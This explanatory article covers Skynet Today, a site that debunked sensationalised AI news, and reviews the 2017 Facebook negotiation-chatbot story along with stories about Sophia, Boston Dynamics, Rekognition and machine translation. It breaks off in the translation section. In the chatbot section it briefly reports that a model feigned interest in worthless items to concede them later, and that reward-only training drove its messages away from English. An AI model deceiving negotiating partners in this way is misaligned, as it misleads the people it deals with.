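# Skynet Today's debunkings of sensational AI news stories

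## The Facebook chatbot experiment and the headlines of 2017

Skynet Today was a website that explained AI news stories which the press had exaggerated or misread. Andrey Kurenkov, then at Stanford, launched it in April 2018 and jokingly named it after the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024), he recalled wanting to "dehype AI". The standard example of the coverage it set out to correct is from the summer of 2017, when news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented their own language. Skynet Today published an article about the story, and *If software is narrative*, a later study of the early chatbot ELIZA, opens with the same story.

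### The negotiation task

The experiment came from Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research and Georgia Tech. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried to build a program that could bargain in ordinary English. Two agents see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items, which always total 10 points for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one agent and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both get everything they want. They exchange messages until one of them signals a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if the records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

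Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and one ball. Agent A values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1. Agent B values a book at 2, a hat at 1 and the ball at 2. The pool is worth 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 to A and 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 to B. If A takes the hats and B takes the rest, A scores 6 and B scores 8. No other division would raise one score without lowering the other, but the agents can still haggle over the ball. If A took it as well as the hats, A would score 7 and B only 6.

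To get examples of people doing this, the team first collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. It paid 15 cents a dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The pairs reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

Training had two stages. The first was supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples. A recurrent neural network, which handles text one word at a time while keeping a running summary of what came before, learned to predict the next word of the human dialogues from the items, their values and the conversation so far. It wrote fluent English but bargained rather badly because it gave in too easily. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own messages instead of copying examples, and training makes the messages that lead to high scores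 more probable. Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated conversations for this stage. They also added a planning step, called "dialogue rollouts", that runs during negotiation. The model drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score.

The researchers then told people on Mechanical Turk that they would be negotiating with other humans, but paired them with four versions of the chatbot. Few seemed to notice.

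| Version | Average score, model vs person | Average when they reached a deal | Share of dialogues ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% |

The version with both additions outscored its human partners. Its own average was 4.6, compared with 4.7 for the plain imitator, because more than four in ten of its negotiations ended without a deal and scored nothing. It tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and people walked away. The same version had won by 8.3 to 4.2 against the supervised model, which gave in far more easily. The team also found cases in which a model showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as a "compromise".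 They described this as deception that nobody had designed.

### Why the messages drifted from English

Scores in this game depend only on the division. In the example above, A earns 6 points whether it writes "I'd like the hats, you can have the rest" or "hats hats to me to me", provided that B's response leads both to record the same split.

After each dialogue, the training rule subtracts μ, the running average of past scores, from A's score *r*. It then adjusts the probability of every word A wrote in proportion to (*r* − μ), multiplied by a discount of 0.95 for each word that came after it. If the running average is 5, a score of 6 gives a push of +1 to the last word of the dialogue and about +0.6 to a word ten places earlier. The push is the same whatever the words are, and no part of the calculation measures whether they are normal English.

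Language drift occurs when a model's messages move away from normal human language because training does not reward keeping to it. The model starts out in English because it learned from people. Further training then makes it more likely to repeat any odd phrasing that happens to precede a good deal. If both agents are learning at once, each can adapt to the other's odd phrasings, and training does not reward either for returning to normal English.

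Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by letting only one agent learn. They froze the other, the supervised model trained on human dialogues, because updating both agents had "led to divergence from human language". The frozen agent cannot learn a private code. If the learning agent lapses into one, its partner still treats the messages as though a person had written them, and the two are liable to record different divisions and score zero. This gives the learning agent an indirect incentive to use plain English. The team also trained the wording directly, making one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

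A Facebook spokesperson told the Atlantic that some adjustments left the conversation readable but produced bad negotiating strategies. The remedy also did not remove all divergence from human language. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on unseen dialogues after reinforcement learning, though the researchers noted that this might partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) later used the same dialogues and measured language and bargaining separately, using perplexity to judge how human-like a model's responses were, and reward and agreement to judge its bargaining.

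### From one sentence to a shutdown

Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017. Its post repeated the explanation about the frozen partner and added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", a phrase that does not appear in the paper. The first coverage was calm. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a news report from the same day, presented the research as a step towards digital assistants.

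Adrienne LaFrance of the Atlantic noticed "a buried line" in Facebook's report that she said gave "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) was quoting her by 16 June. Her follow-up a week later, republished as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), contained a full sample. An agent labelled Bob writes "i can i i everything else", and one labelled Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me", repeating the last two words many times. Much of the later coverage used extracts from this exchange as illustrations.

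The fact-checking site BOOM reconstructed what happened next. On 14 July Fast Company's design site published an article under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in the article that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". The article attributed the drift to a programming mistake and suggested that this might be the most sophisticated negotiation software in the world, though its scores against people hardly support that. Snopes, another fact-checking site, reprinted a long passage and found no dystopian scaremongering in it. But Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, a short summary for technical readers, picked out the sentence "Then they stopped it", which a reader who knew nothing about training runs could easily take as describing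 an emergency.

The timing also helped the story spread. On 15 July Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. On 24 July Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such doomsday talk irresponsible, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The chatbot story resurfaced as news at the end of the month. BOOM traced one chain of copying from the website Inquisitr on 29 July to Tech Times on 30 July, then to the Indian news agency IANS, and from there to most of the Indian press. IANS placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but Facebook had described it publicly six weeks earlier.

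Between 30 July and 1 August, headlines focused on the shutdown. The Telegraph ran "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", which Kahn (2026) recalled in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, when a social network for AI agents revived the theme. The technology site BGR wrote that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), and the Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

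The British robotics professor Kevin Warwick gave the alarm some credibility. In International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment*, he called the result an important milestone and warned that such an ability "could be lethal" in military robots. His concern about machines that can act physically and whose messages people cannot read is reasonable, but Facebook's agents could only divide imaginary hats.

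### The replies and the corrections

Batra responded in a Facebook post on 31 July, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". In a passage that Netimperative reproduced, he wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment was not "shutting down AI"; if it were, every AI researcher would be doing so whenever they stopped a job on a machine. The agents had never been part of a Facebook product. Batra also pointed out that research on agents inventing their own codes was a well-established subfield with decades of publications. In March 2017, for instance, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI had released a study designed to make such codes emerge.

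Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He did confirm that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal and the agents had stopped using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments." The team then used established techniques to keep the next ones in English. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM much the same, though he allowed that reprogramming the bots probably did mean switching them off briefly. The timing also counts against a panic, since Facebook described the drift from English and its remedy together in June and released the code at the same time.

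Several outlets published corrections that week. Gizmodo reported that Facebook had ended the bots' conversation because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and compared the story's growth to a game of telephone. Quartz quoted Batra as saying that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward", and suggested that the bot learning to lie was perhaps more worrying. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI creating its own language is nothing to be afraid of* (2017) linked the shutdown headlines to reports based on the Fast Company article.

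The corrections were right about the shutdown but less reliable about how the system worked. Gizmodo repeated Fast Company's statement that it was a "generative adversarial network", a design in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to detect them, but Lewis and colleagues do not describe such a design. The Register blamed a "software bug", whereas Lewis said the code did what the team had asked of it and the reward left something out. IANS, a news agency that had helped to spread the story, reported Batra's complaint on 2 August. Business Standard published that report as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), with an opening sentence that still included the mistaken claim that Facebook had shut down an AI system.

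Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that journalists shared some of the blame with corporate laboratories that promoted their results too aggressively. Facebook's announcement gives his view some support. It referred to the agents' "own language" and said the bots could "think intelligently about what to say".

### Whether the messages were a language

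The researchers and the sceptics disagreed on this question, and the headlines were not entirely wrong. Lewis told Snopes that the agents had, "in some sense", a simple language that people found hard to follow. Batra compared it to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. The spokesperson who talked to the Atlantic said that conversations like Bob and Alice's sometimes still ended in successful deals. Kahn goes further and translates one of Bob's lines as a bid for three items, with everything else going to Alice.

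Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and then an intern at OpenAI, took the opposite view in The Register. He said that agents with a very limited task develop something closer to Morse code, and that the result need not resemble language at all unless they are explicitly taught syntax and grammar. The linguist Mark Liberman of the University of Pennsylvania thought the answer depended on what one means by "language". When asked whether the bots' output might be the start of a new and lasting kind of language, he told the Atlantic "probably not", but added that there was too little information to be sure. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, Liberman wrote that it is easy to set up artificial worlds in which communication procedures evolve, and that the Facebook chatbots were "apparently" an example.

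The sample supports only the weaker description. Alice's six messages are nearly identical, and Bob's differ mostly in how many times "i" occurs. If the repetitions stand for quantities, as Batra's comparison implies, their number should rise and fall with the number of items Bob wants. Readers cannot check this, because Nextgov printed the exchange without the agents' values or the final division. The occasional successful deals do not settle the question either, because two agents that train together could learn to always split the pool the same way and so agree without telling each other anything.

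## How Skynet Today began and how it tested news claims

Kurenkov started working on the website in 2017, the year of the Facebook headlines. He told the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2024 that AI was becoming more mainstream at the time and that some of the sensational coverage annoyed him. As an example, he recalled Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, treating AlphaGo as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming. AGI means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten the best human players but could do nothing else, and Kurenkov thought the inference made little sense "from a technical perspective". He was speaking from memory and added "or something", so his account may not match what Kissinger said.

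Kurenkov planned to take stories that the mainstream press had not quite understood and explain the technical side to a broad readership in short articles. He had some practice from a personal blog he kept before Stanford and a 10,000-word history of deep learning he wrote to learn about the subject. Skynet Today went online with a few stories in April 2018. About a month later, a team of undergraduates launched The Gradient, a magazine that Kurenkov also helped to edit. It was slightly more technical than Skynet Today and meant for conversation among people in AI.

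The name came to him in 2017. He wanted it to resemble a newspaper title, hence "Today", and he thought "Skynet Today" sounded fun. He wasn't entirely sure about it, because people might "mistake it for the opposite" of what it was.

### Who wrote for it, and what they wrote

Kurenkov mainly ran the website and wrote for it, but he meant for others to write for it too. Skynet Today's *Requests for Articles*, a call for contributors apparently from 2019, described the website as a platform for people with expertise in AI, "such as AI researchers, engineers, and students", to separate fact from fiction for readers who knew less. Lana Sinapayen wrote about the humanoid robot Sophia. Sharon Zhou, who was doing a doctorate at Stanford at the same time as Kurenkov, wrote an editorial on machine translation. A course page at OHSU, a medical university in Oregon, recommended the editorial to students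 as a "great overview" of the limits of such systems. By May 2020 Zhou and Kurenkov were also discussing the week's stories on the podcast Last Week in AI.

The website's three kinds of article included briefs, which each covered one recent news story or new topic, and editorials, which were longer, more opinionated and less tied to the news. Skynet Today asked for one editorial about the word "AI", which headlines often applied to fairly simple statistical techniques, as though a single magical entity kept gaining abilities. The writer was to review how the press used the word and propose guidelines for when to use it.

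The third kind was the digest, a roundup of AI news with a short comment on each story. It began in May 2018 as "Skynet This Week", although for a while it came out every two weeks, and it later grew into the newsletter Last Week in AI.

### How a brief handled a story

A brief had to "summarize and comment on" the news, in that order. *Sophia the Robot, More Marketing Machine Than AI Marvel?* (Sinapayen, 2018) starts with a checkable event under the heading "What Happened". In October 2018, the government of Azerbaijan granted an electronic visa to Sophia, a robot made by the Hong Kong firm Hanson. Sinapayen then points out that the electronic form of the visa was "not incidental", before discussing the robot's abilities.

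The call for contributors indicates what was supposed to follow. The writer of a brief on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and pictures made with neural networks, was to explain what they are, describe their uses and their reception in the media, and summarise what experts expected in the immediate future. The writer of one on military AI was to describe the current state of the technology and say what was "genuinely of concern" and what was "just hype and fearmongering". For AI start-ups, the writer was to review the recent news and say what people could realistically expect of new companies, given that some "AI-powered" businesses were using people to do the work.

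A brief described the event, the technology and the media coverage, in that order, and ended with a judgement informed by experts. That judgement could be mixed. The military prompt is written on the assumption that some worries will prove justified, which makes it a fairer test than one that asks only whether a story is false. But the call for contributors does not specify how many experts a writer should consult, or what to do if they disagree. One of its proposed editorials was to examine how media coverage affects public opinion of AI, but the prompt already answered much of that question by stating that exaggerated coverage was in no small part responsible for the public's expectations and fears.

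Skynet Today launched more than eight months after The Register and Snopes published corrections to the Facebook chatbot story, so its own article could not have stopped the story from spreading. But a late article can bring together scattered evidence for people who still remember the headline.

The chatbot story also shows why the order of a brief is useful. "Facebook shut down its chatbots because they invented a language" combines claims about an event, a motive and a technology. The researchers had stopped some experiments, but not in a panic, and specialists disagreed about whether the messages amounted to a language. A writer who called the whole sentence true or false would be wrong about at least one of these claims.

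### Two checks from the digests

The digests applied the same habits in a few sentences. In November 2018 the American business news channel CNBC ran a headline calling Amazon's reduced holiday hiring a sign that the company was turning to automation and robots. Amazon was taking on 100,000 temporary workers, 20,000 fewer than the year before. Last Week in AI's *Skynet This Week #13* (2018) accepted that robots might be the reason, but noted that CNBC's own article said Amazon had hired more full-time warehouse staff that year. Amazon's new minimum wage of $15 an hour was another possible explanation.

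The objection is a good one because the number of temporary workers can fall without robots replacing anyone, if permanent staff take over their work. To show an effect of automation, CNBC would have needed to know whether Amazon was using less total labour per order. The digest claimed only that the hiring figures left the cause unclear, not that automation had no effect.

The next story, two weeks later, was about Zora, a small humanoid robot that a French nursing facility was trying out as a companion for elderly patients. The New York Times had profiled it under the headline "Meet Zora, the Robot Caregiver". Last Week in AI's *Skynet This Week #14* explained in its second sentence that an unseen human operator controlled the robot's movements and speech. A patient's fondness for Zora may therefore show something about how people respond to a small machine with a face, but it isn't evidence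 that software can hold a conversation with them.

Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have made either comment, the first by reading past a headline and the second by asking who was doing the work.

### Advice for reporters

Kurenkov wrote *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers* to help reporters avoid such mistakes. He based its recommendations on his and his colleagues' observations and on those of AI researchers they surveyed online and at the Stanford AI Lab. His introduction does not say how many people answered or how he weighed their replies, so they are not a measure of what AI researchers as a whole think. He admits that researchers do not always follow the recommendations themselves.

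Kurenkov describes a range of AI coverage, from tabloids and clickbait sites, whose portrayals are closer to science fiction than to reality, to the New York Times and Wired. He praises two of their reporters, Cade Metz and Tom Simonite. But he argues that even responsible coverage can spread subtle misconceptions, often unintentionally, through "choice of wording, imagery, or analogy". A fact-checker would have trouble catching these, since every statement in such an article may be true.

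The chatbot headline "the bots invented their own language" presents the bots as acting on their own and leaves out the people who chose the reward. Aspen Digital, which published a rubric for good AI reporting in 2026, advises writers to name the people who make the decisions and to avoid verbs such as "believes" and "understands" for software. Under that rule, a duller but less alarming headline might be "Researchers rewarded two programs only for the deal, and the programs' messages stopped following normal English".

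The best examples of misleading imagery and analogy come from a later guide, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which drew on more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. On their blog, AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 2019 CNN report about AI tools for medical diagnosis. The tools look for patterns in medical images, but the picture at the top of the report showed a robot arm shaking hands with a person. They also object to the common comparison between deep learning and the human brain, because it implies that software learns as people do and makes claims that it is sentient easier to believe.

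Kapoor and Narayanan sort the pitfalls into four groups.

| Group | Number of pitfalls | One of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons between AI and people | 4 | Illustrating software with humanoid robots |
| Exaggerated, wrong or untestable claims | 6 | Comparing AI tools with electricity or the industrial revolution, without evidence |
| Uncritical use of self-interested sources | 2 | Repeating a company's publicity terms |
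| Neglect of limitations | 6 | Leaving the problems to the end of the article |

Only two pitfalls deal directly with a reporter's sources, but Kapoor and Narayanan give the subject more weight than that number suggests. Their post begins by observing that companies hype their products, and two of its three main examples are articles that relied on a company. Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in a 1,500-word New York Times feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, an educational product. The article relied almost entirely on company spokespeople, borrowed from the firm's publicity and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax closed in May 2022. The other article, published by the Financial Times in 2021, was about software for supervising exams remotely and quoted almost nobody except the software's creators.

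This diagnosis differs from the one in Kurenkov's introduction, which blames how outlets portray the technology. A reporter could choose verbs and pictures carefully and still repeat a company's claim that its product is 95% accurate without asking how that was measured. The Bakpax case also complicates Kurenkov's division between good and bad outlets, since it comes from a newspaper he holds up as a model, though it supports his view that reputable outlets can mislead. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for recurring faults but do not estimate how common each one is.

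Nieman Lab summarises several studies suggesting that AI coverage is mostly led by industry and generally positive, even uncritical. If so, the chatbot scare was a memorable exception, and a website that concentrated on frightening stories would have missed much of the hype.

### Researchers as judges of their own coverage

Skynet Today relied on AI researchers to say when the press was wrong about AI. They understand the systems, but their careers and reputations depend on how the public sees their field. Kurenkov acknowledges that "we are both invested and sensitive to how AI is portrayed in the media." He gives this as the reason researchers care about the coverage, but doesn't ask whether it might also affect their judgement. Even an honest researcher is more likely to notice an article that makes the field look sinister or foolish than one that makes it look a little more impressive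 than it is.

Researchers can also be the source of hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that the media "and even some researchers themselves" credit AI systems, without good grounds, with language understanding, general reasoning or even sentience. AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) gives researchers ten tips, including to avoid words such as "general", "best" and "first" unless they can supply the context to support them. Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues interviewed 108 machine learning researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which treats hype as something researchers have to deal with in their own work and writing.

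In their eleventh pitfall, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against treating company spokespeople "and researchers" as neutral parties, meaning mainly the researchers who built the tool in question. *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, which Kapoor wrote with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen for the Columbia Journalism Review, goes further and challenges the idea that only people in the technology industry can explain AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told them about a story in which a vendor said its tool would revolutionise mental health care. She said the people with the relevant expertise were those who know how therapy works.

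Skynet Today was built around expertise in AI, which left a gap. A machine learning researcher can explain how a program classifies messages, but is not especially qualified to say whether it helps a depressed patient. Skynet Today's call for contributors invited people to write on "other topics relevant to AI", but it was aimed at researchers, engineers and students of AI, and it did not require them to declare ties to the companies they discussed.

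Reporters still have reason to consult researchers. The Columbia Journalism Review guide describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health technology company Epic released in 2016. Hundreds of US hospitals used it although nobody outside the company had validated it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it and found that it worked much worse than advertised. They had the technical skill to check the claim and had not made the product.

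An LSE guide for reporters (2021) suggests a way to use such expertise without simply repeating it. The technology journalist Karen Hao calls other researchers, asks them to explain a piece of work, and then summarizes it in her own words so they can correct her. Fast Company's article on the chatbots might have benefited from this. It quoted Batra's accurate explanation that the agents were not rewarded for keeping to English, but still attributed the drift to a programming mistake.

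Batra and Lewis worked for Facebook, so they had an interest in denying that anything alarming had happened. Readers could at least compare the denial with the company's June announcement. But the "own language" phrase came from that same announcement, so a reporter who trusted Facebook could have accepted the exaggeration as easily as the correction.

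## Four other stories it examined, and how the verdicts held up

The alarm about Facebook's chatbots came from reports that treated a small experiment as a sign of what was coming. Skynet Today examined similar stories about the robot Sophia, Boston Dynamics' walking machines, Amazon's face recognition service and machine translation. Later advances don't change whether a verdict on what a system could do in 2018 was right. They can make a prediction out of date, though, and a headline such as "Not even close!" is easy to mistake for a prediction.

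### Sophia

Sinapayen asked in the headline whether Sophia was "More Marketing Machine Than AI Marvel". By the time Azerbaijan granted the robot a visa, Charlie Rose had interviewed it for the American programme 60 Minutes, and it had appeared with Ethiopia's prime minister at a televised press conference. In *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) had already objected that AI is a technology and "not an individual, object, or sentient being".

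The best evidence about the robot's speech comes from inside the company. Thomas Riccio, a theatre director, wrote characters for Hanson's robots from 2005 and was the firm's creative director until early 2019. In *Sophia Robot*, Riccio (2021) repeats an account by Ben Goertzel, the firm's former chief scientist, of three ways Sophia operated. In the simplest, the robot delivered words that staff had written in advance, which they used for speeches and sometimes for interviews when they knew the questions beforehand. In the second, a chatbot chose a reply from a large stock of templates according to the context, and occasionally took one from the internet or generated one partly at random. The third used OpenCog, software designed with AGI in mind but still mostly at the research stage.

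At first, staff scripted 90% of Sophia's events. Later the robot could switch between scripts and the chatbot, or run on the chatbot alone. At a Rhode Island School of Design graduation, Sophia asked the school's president when it could start as a student and said it had searched the web and liked the faculty. Riccio had scripted the exchange and rehearsed it with the president. Sophia's look of recognition was also partly a routine. As of 2019, Hanson's robots stored about 30 faces, and when a familiar person appeared, the software widened the robot's eyes and tilted its head while it determined whom to greet.

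An interview with questions agreed in advance therefore reveals almost nothing about the software. Unplanned questions are a better test, and Business Insider tried some at a Lisbon technology conference in 2017. The reporter judged the answers to range from impressive to nonsensical in the interview, which the World Economic Forum (2017) republished. A chatbot that picks from templates would produce this pattern, since it does well when a question resembles one its writers expected.

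Riccio admires the project and thinks of social robots as a kind of performer, so his description of Sophia as "more art than industry" is harder to dismiss than a rival's criticism would be. Goertzel defended the impression the robot gave. According to Geek Insider's *Sophia the Robot*, he said that believing thinking machines had already arrived was "a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there". This compares two beliefs about the future of AI but doesn't address whether the show was accurate. Progress since then has fit Goertzel's optimism better than the views of people who expected little, but it came mainly through large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Sophia's scripts were no evidence that this progress was coming.

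*Threat or Trailblazer*, a thesis at Utrecht University, examined how the press covered Sophia. It closely analysed the wording of 111 online news articles in English and also used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together. Several recurring topics presented Sophia as more competent than it was, and the coverage also showed traces of moral panic. The thesis concludes that some news media passed on the company's misleading marketing. Its author collected the articles by hand for an exploratory study, so the results cannot show what share of all Sophia coverage was at fault.

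The sceptical answer to Sinapayen's question is therefore well supported for the Sophia of 2018. It doesn't extend to talking robots in general, because a robot connected to a current language model can fluently answer most questions that no writer foresaw.

### Boston Dynamics

The robots in this story could do what the videos showed. In February 2018 Boston Dynamics released a video of one four-legged SpotMini opening a door for another, and Quartz's *Boston Dynamics new Spot Mini is like Jurassic Park but real* opened with a regretful announcement that "the end is nigh". When the company's humanoid robot Atlas jogged across a lawn that May, Vice called the firm a "real-life Cyberdyne Systems", after the company that builds Skynet in the Terminator films. Both articles were partly joking, but the joke depended on readers seeing the robot as a machine that had decided to go somewhere.

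Skynet Today gave its verdict in a headline, "Boston Dynamics' robots — impressive, but far from the Terminator". In the September 2018 digest *Skynet This Week #9*, Aryabumi and Arora (2018) covered the same company more soberly. They quoted a line from the New York Times that the robot "only looks like it thinks for itself", and were interested in whether SpotMini, due to go on sale the following year, was mature enough to earn money.

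Some of the robots were more autonomous than others. BINJ's *The Fantasy Robots of Boston Dynamics* describes the LS3, an earlier pack-carrying robot for the US military. It could follow a printed code by itself, but a person with a remote control directed anything more complicated, so "most of the mind in LS3 is that of a human being". The project lost its funding in 2015, partly because the engine was too noisy for reconnaissance. SpotMini was more independent. *Tech update robots are running and sprinting and jumping even doing backflips*, citing The Verge, describes a 2018 office demonstration in which an operator first helped SpotMini map the area. The robot then found its own way around and up the stairs, using cameras to avoid obstacles.

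Marc Raibert, the company's founder, called the software involved "low-level AI" in a 2019 interview quoted in Hot Air's *Is the world ready for Boston Dynamics' robots?* (2019). He meant the control systems that keep the machine upright and balanced by continually correcting the legs as the ground changes. This is a hard problem, and the company had made real progress on it, but a system can solve it perfectly without choosing a destination or having any reason to go there. Viewers see the robot balancing and assume it has a purpose. Inverse's *Everyone Is Worried About the Boston Dynamics Robots, But They Shouldn't Be* similarly pointed out at the time that a robot in one of the videos was doing what its programmers had told it to do.

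This division of labour lasted for years. According to an archived summary of Knight (2024), *The Man Who Made Robots Dance Now Wants Them to Think*, people still supplied most of the intelligence behind the robots' stunts, and Raibert wanted to change this.

By late 2026, AI models could control humanoid robots. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a new model for robots and reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Language models not built specifically for robots can also control a humanoid. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested several on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. People still set the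 tasks, but the models now make many of the decisions that engineers and operators made in 2018.

"Far from the Terminator" was accurate about the robots in the videos, but it gave no date by which robots might get closer. Anyone who took it as reassurance about the next ten years inferred a forecast that wasn't there. Skynet Today worded its comment on Moxi, a hospital robot that delivered supplies to nurses, more safely. In 2019 Last Week in AI wrote that Moxi was "currently limited" to preprogrammed routes and schedules, which left open the possibility of a better robot. The same comment also predicted without qualification that Moxi would not replace nurses, though the robot did not deal with patients directly.

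The Terminator comparison also drew attention away from the people who buy such robots. In 2021, Fortune reported that New York's police had withdrawn their robot dog after a public backlash. Boston Dynamics now emphasises its commitment not to weaponise its robots and to keep their use within privacy and civil rights law, according to TIME (2026). Robots can be weaponised or used to violate privacy and civil rights even when people control them remotely.

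### Amazon Rekognition

Police forces could already buy Rekognition when the story broke, so the possible harm did not depend on future advances. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software matched 28 members to photographs of other people. The ACLU kept Amazon's default settings and paid $12.33 for the test.

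Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If that means 11 of the 28, the software wrongly matched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 other members. The numbers are small, but Snow pointed to academic research that had already found face recognition less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

Skynet Today's headline, "Amazon Rekognition Mistook Congressmen for Criminals? A Closer Look", gives no verdict on the claim. The word "criminals" needs correcting. MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software* reported matches with "known criminals", but police take mugshots when they arrest people, before any court has found them guilty. Rekognition estimated how alike two faces were, not whether anyone had committed a crime.

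The serious dispute was over the confidence threshold, the score that two photographs must reach before the system reports a match. Raising it reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more true ones. Amazon replied that its default of 80% suited general purposes and that it recommended 99% where accuracy mattered greatly, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ‘Rekognition’ Falsely Identifies 28 Congress Members as Criminals* (2018) reports that Amazon considered the default good enough for identifying, for example, celebrities on social media or relatives in family photographs. Amazon also ran a similar comparison and announced very different results, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

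Amazon had a point. The ACLU tested the product at its default settings, so its 28 matches don't show how often a careful police force would make mistakes at a 99% confidence threshold. But Amazon's advice had been inconsistent. *About-Face*, a timeline by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the recommended threshold through Amazon's public statements and then at a police department.

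| Threshold | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| 80% | Amazon's default, which the ACLU used |
| 85% | An example of police use in a blog post, before the ACLU's test |
| 95% | A spokesperson's reply to the test |
| 99% | Amazon's blog post criticising the test |
| No minimum | A police system in Washington County, Oregon |

The Oregon case weakened Amazon's defence the most. Gizmodo found that the department's system returned the five closest faces however low their scores were, and that Amazon had helped design the arrangement. If each person appears only once in the database, at least four of those five faces belong to somebody else, and all five do if the person in the picture isn't in the database. Amazon's head of AI services answered that people reviewed every lead, and a spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". The company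 later returned to recommending 99%.

Human review is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it sounds. POGO compares a search result to a police line-up. Officers should tell the witness that the culprit may be absent, because otherwise the witness tends to pick the person who looks most similar. A ranked list of five faces can lead a reviewer to make the same mistake.

The size of the database matters too. The ACLU compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons. The 28 false matches come to about one for every 480,000 comparisons, and by that measure the software was extremely accurate. Yet it wrongly matched one member in 19, because it compared each of them with 25,000 photographs. A police force with a larger database would be more likely to get a false match for any given person, unless it raised the threshold.

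Scrutiny therefore weakened the claim that "the software thinks lawmakers are criminals" but led to a more precise complaint, that Amazon sold police a tool with an unsuitable default and left the choice of threshold to them. Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, two of the mismatched representatives, demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive on the day the results came out, according to the ACLU.

Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Police kept using other companies' products, and the harm the ACLU had warned of has happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a man on a shop's security video.

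### Machine translation

The translation story began with a claim that researchers had tested. In 2016 Google described some of its system's output as "nearly indistinguishable" from human translation, in a hedged remark on page 18 of a technical paper. Microsoft was bolder on 14 March 2018, when it published a paper that announced "human parity" in its title, as Slator, a translation industry news site, noted with some amusement. The title also restricted the claim to news translated from Chinese into English. The Week was less careful, writing in *Microsoft's translation treason* that AI "can now even match humans".

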